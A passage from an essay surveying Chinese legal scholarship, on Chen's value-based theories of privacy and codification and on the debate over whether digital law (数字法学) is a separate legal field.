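Zhu's approach also covers ordinary data more easily, because it treats privacy as only the most sensitive part of personal information. Chen has to ask when facts such as age and height together form a portrait of a particular individual. He leaves that question open, although it is central to the business of any company that profiles its customers.

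A rights model may differ fairly little from its rivals in practice. Zhu accepts that the statute should consist mainly of duties and prohibitions, with the right as a backup.

### Which branches of law can have a code

Chen argues that a single value explains why the law protects personal information. In *法典化与法体系的内部构成* ("Codification and the Internal Structure of the Legal System"), published in the Peking University journal *中外法学* in October 2022, he gave values a similar role in determining which branches of law can have a code.

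Codification was popular at the time. China had adopted its Civil Code in 2020, and that November Xi Jinping called for codes in other areas where conditions were ripe. Zhou Guangquan, in *法典化时代的刑法典修订* ("Revising the Criminal Code in an Age of Codification"), wanted an upgraded criminal code that would absorb the penalties in other statutes, such as those on terrorism and espionage. Chen observes that specialists in almost every branch of law took a code to be a systematic body of law with a general part, and assumed that their own branch could supply both.

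Chen objects that the formula describes a finished code without explaining what makes one possible. His own explanation starts from the division of law into branches. He argues that a branch can have a code only if it is complete in its values (价值完备性), and that some branches are not.

The article's abstract does not define completeness or list the branches that have it. He Songwei (2025), in *领域法学的理论反思与证成* ("Field Law: Theoretical Reflection and Justification"), cites the article to support the view that civil law gets its completeness from party autonomy, the principle that people may arrange their own affairs. The Civil Code's rule on fraud may illustrate this view. It applies to sales, building contracts and wills, and party autonomy explains why, since fraud undermines free choice in all three.

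Completeness plausibly requires that a branch's own values be able to explain most of its rules and settle most conflicts among them. It cannot require a single value, because the Civil Code's principles also include fairness, good faith and care for the environment.

Environmental law is a harder case. Wang (2022), in *Innovations in Constructing the Framework of China's Environmental Code*, attributes the Civil Code's success partly to existing civil statutes and the private-law character of its subject. Environmental law is much broader. Statutes on natural resources, for instance, may serve both conservation and economic use. According to He Songwei, Wang would keep such statutes out of an environmental code, while other scholars would include those that directly serve conservation. The disagreement may reflect the lack of a settled way to rank environmental law's aims.

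Chen's test also depends on how lawyers identify a branch's values. *反思"提取公因式"* ("Rethinking 'Extracting Common Factors'", 2024) agrees that drafting a general part involves more than collecting the rules the rest of a code has in common. It recommends that drafters start by giving the branch's existing practice the morally best purpose that fits it. Skilled lawyers could probably find an attractive purpose for almost any branch, so Chen's test will exclude very little unless he has a stricter method.

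### Whether digital law is a separate field

Chinese scholars use "digital law" (数字法学) for research on data, algorithms, online platforms and AI. Song and Zhao's 2024 survey, *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）* ("Foundations and Expansion of Digital Law Research in China, 2018–2023"), reports that the subject has grown quickly since 2017. In 2023 an official policy document listed digital law among the new legal disciplines that universities should develop, without settling how it relates to the rest of law. Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* ("How Law Journals Should Respond to Digital Law"), calls it one of the fastest-growing legal disciplines but acknowledges that critics still accuse it of anti-intellectualism and speculation.

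Supporters argue that digital problems do not fit within a single branch of law. A dispute over a platform's data may involve the company, its users and the government. Peng Chengxin (2024), in *领域法学视野下的数字法问题* ("Digital Law from the Perspective of Field Law"), therefore proposes treating digital law as a "field", which starts from a social problem and takes rules from whichever branches can help. *从部门立法到领域立法* ("From Legislation by Branch to Legislation by Field", 2024) applies the same idea to statutes, arguing that legislating branch by branch fragments the rules.

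Mei Xiaying (2024), in *复杂系统与智能涌现* ("Complex Systems and the Emergence of Intelligence"), calls for a deeper change, arguing that lawyers misunderstand digital systems because they usually break problems into parts, while these systems have to be studied as wholes. Ma Changshan, one of the scholars in Song and Zhao's survey, goes further and regards digital law as an upgrade of modern law in general.

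*数字法学真的来了吗？* ("Has Digital Law Really Arrived?", 2024) rejects all this, arguing that digital law has neither problems nor a theory of its own. Its problems are essentially technical, and lawyers can deal with them by improving existing theory. *论数字法学研究范式的转向* ("On the Shift of Research Paradigm in Digital Law", 2024) answers a related charge, that the subject has drifted away from law. It points out that researchers in the field still study legal relations and use technology only as evidence. This is a fair defence of their work, but it partly supports the sceptics, because a subject that relies on ordinary legal relations has less need for separate foundations. Zheng Zhihang takes a more moderate view in *当代中国数字法学的自主性构建* ("Building an Autonomous Digital Jurisprudence in Contemporary China", 2024), in which digital law continues and extends existing concepts and adds new ones where practice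 requires them.

American critics of internet law once compared it to a "law of the horse", arguing that many rules affect horses but that this does not make horse law a serious discipline. Supporters of field law reply that a real field needs features that unite it and set it apart from others. He Songwei points out that horses meet this requirement too. In his view, research on any topic can usefully combine several branches, but it becomes an independent discipline only when it develops its own research paradigm, with shared theories and standards.

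A field can be useful well before that. Chinese consumer law lets people who buy goods at a distance return them without giving a reason. This departs from freedom of contract, but it makes sense because buyers know less about the goods than the seller does. Work across branches of law can also reveal excessive punishment. A company that leaked thousands of medical files might face punitive damages, an administrative fine and a criminal fine. Each penalty could be reasonable alone, but the total could be too high if nobody coordinates them.

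Chen's view that some branches cannot have a code leaves open where digital law belongs, but his other work gives some reason to doubt that it is a separate branch. In the privacy article, Chen argues that newspapers, cameras and the internet created new ways to violate privacy but did not create its value. The manager wrongs the employee in the same way whether her file is on paper or on a server. Song and Zhao cite Chen's 2022 article on government by algorithm as a criticism of the idea that rule by algorithms amounts to the rule of law.

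Lawyers can still treat digital law as a field in He Songwei's looser sense, because coordinating rules from several branches does not require a distinctive value. A digital code would be much harder to justify by Chen's test, because it would have to bring together privacy, competition, free speech and the safety of machines under values of its own. Peng's proposal gives a central place to "digital justice", but Song and Zhao found that some scholars use that term for quicker and fairer dispute resolution online, and others for a fair distribution of the benefits of technology. Its supporters would need to agree on what it means before it could serve as a code's unifying value.
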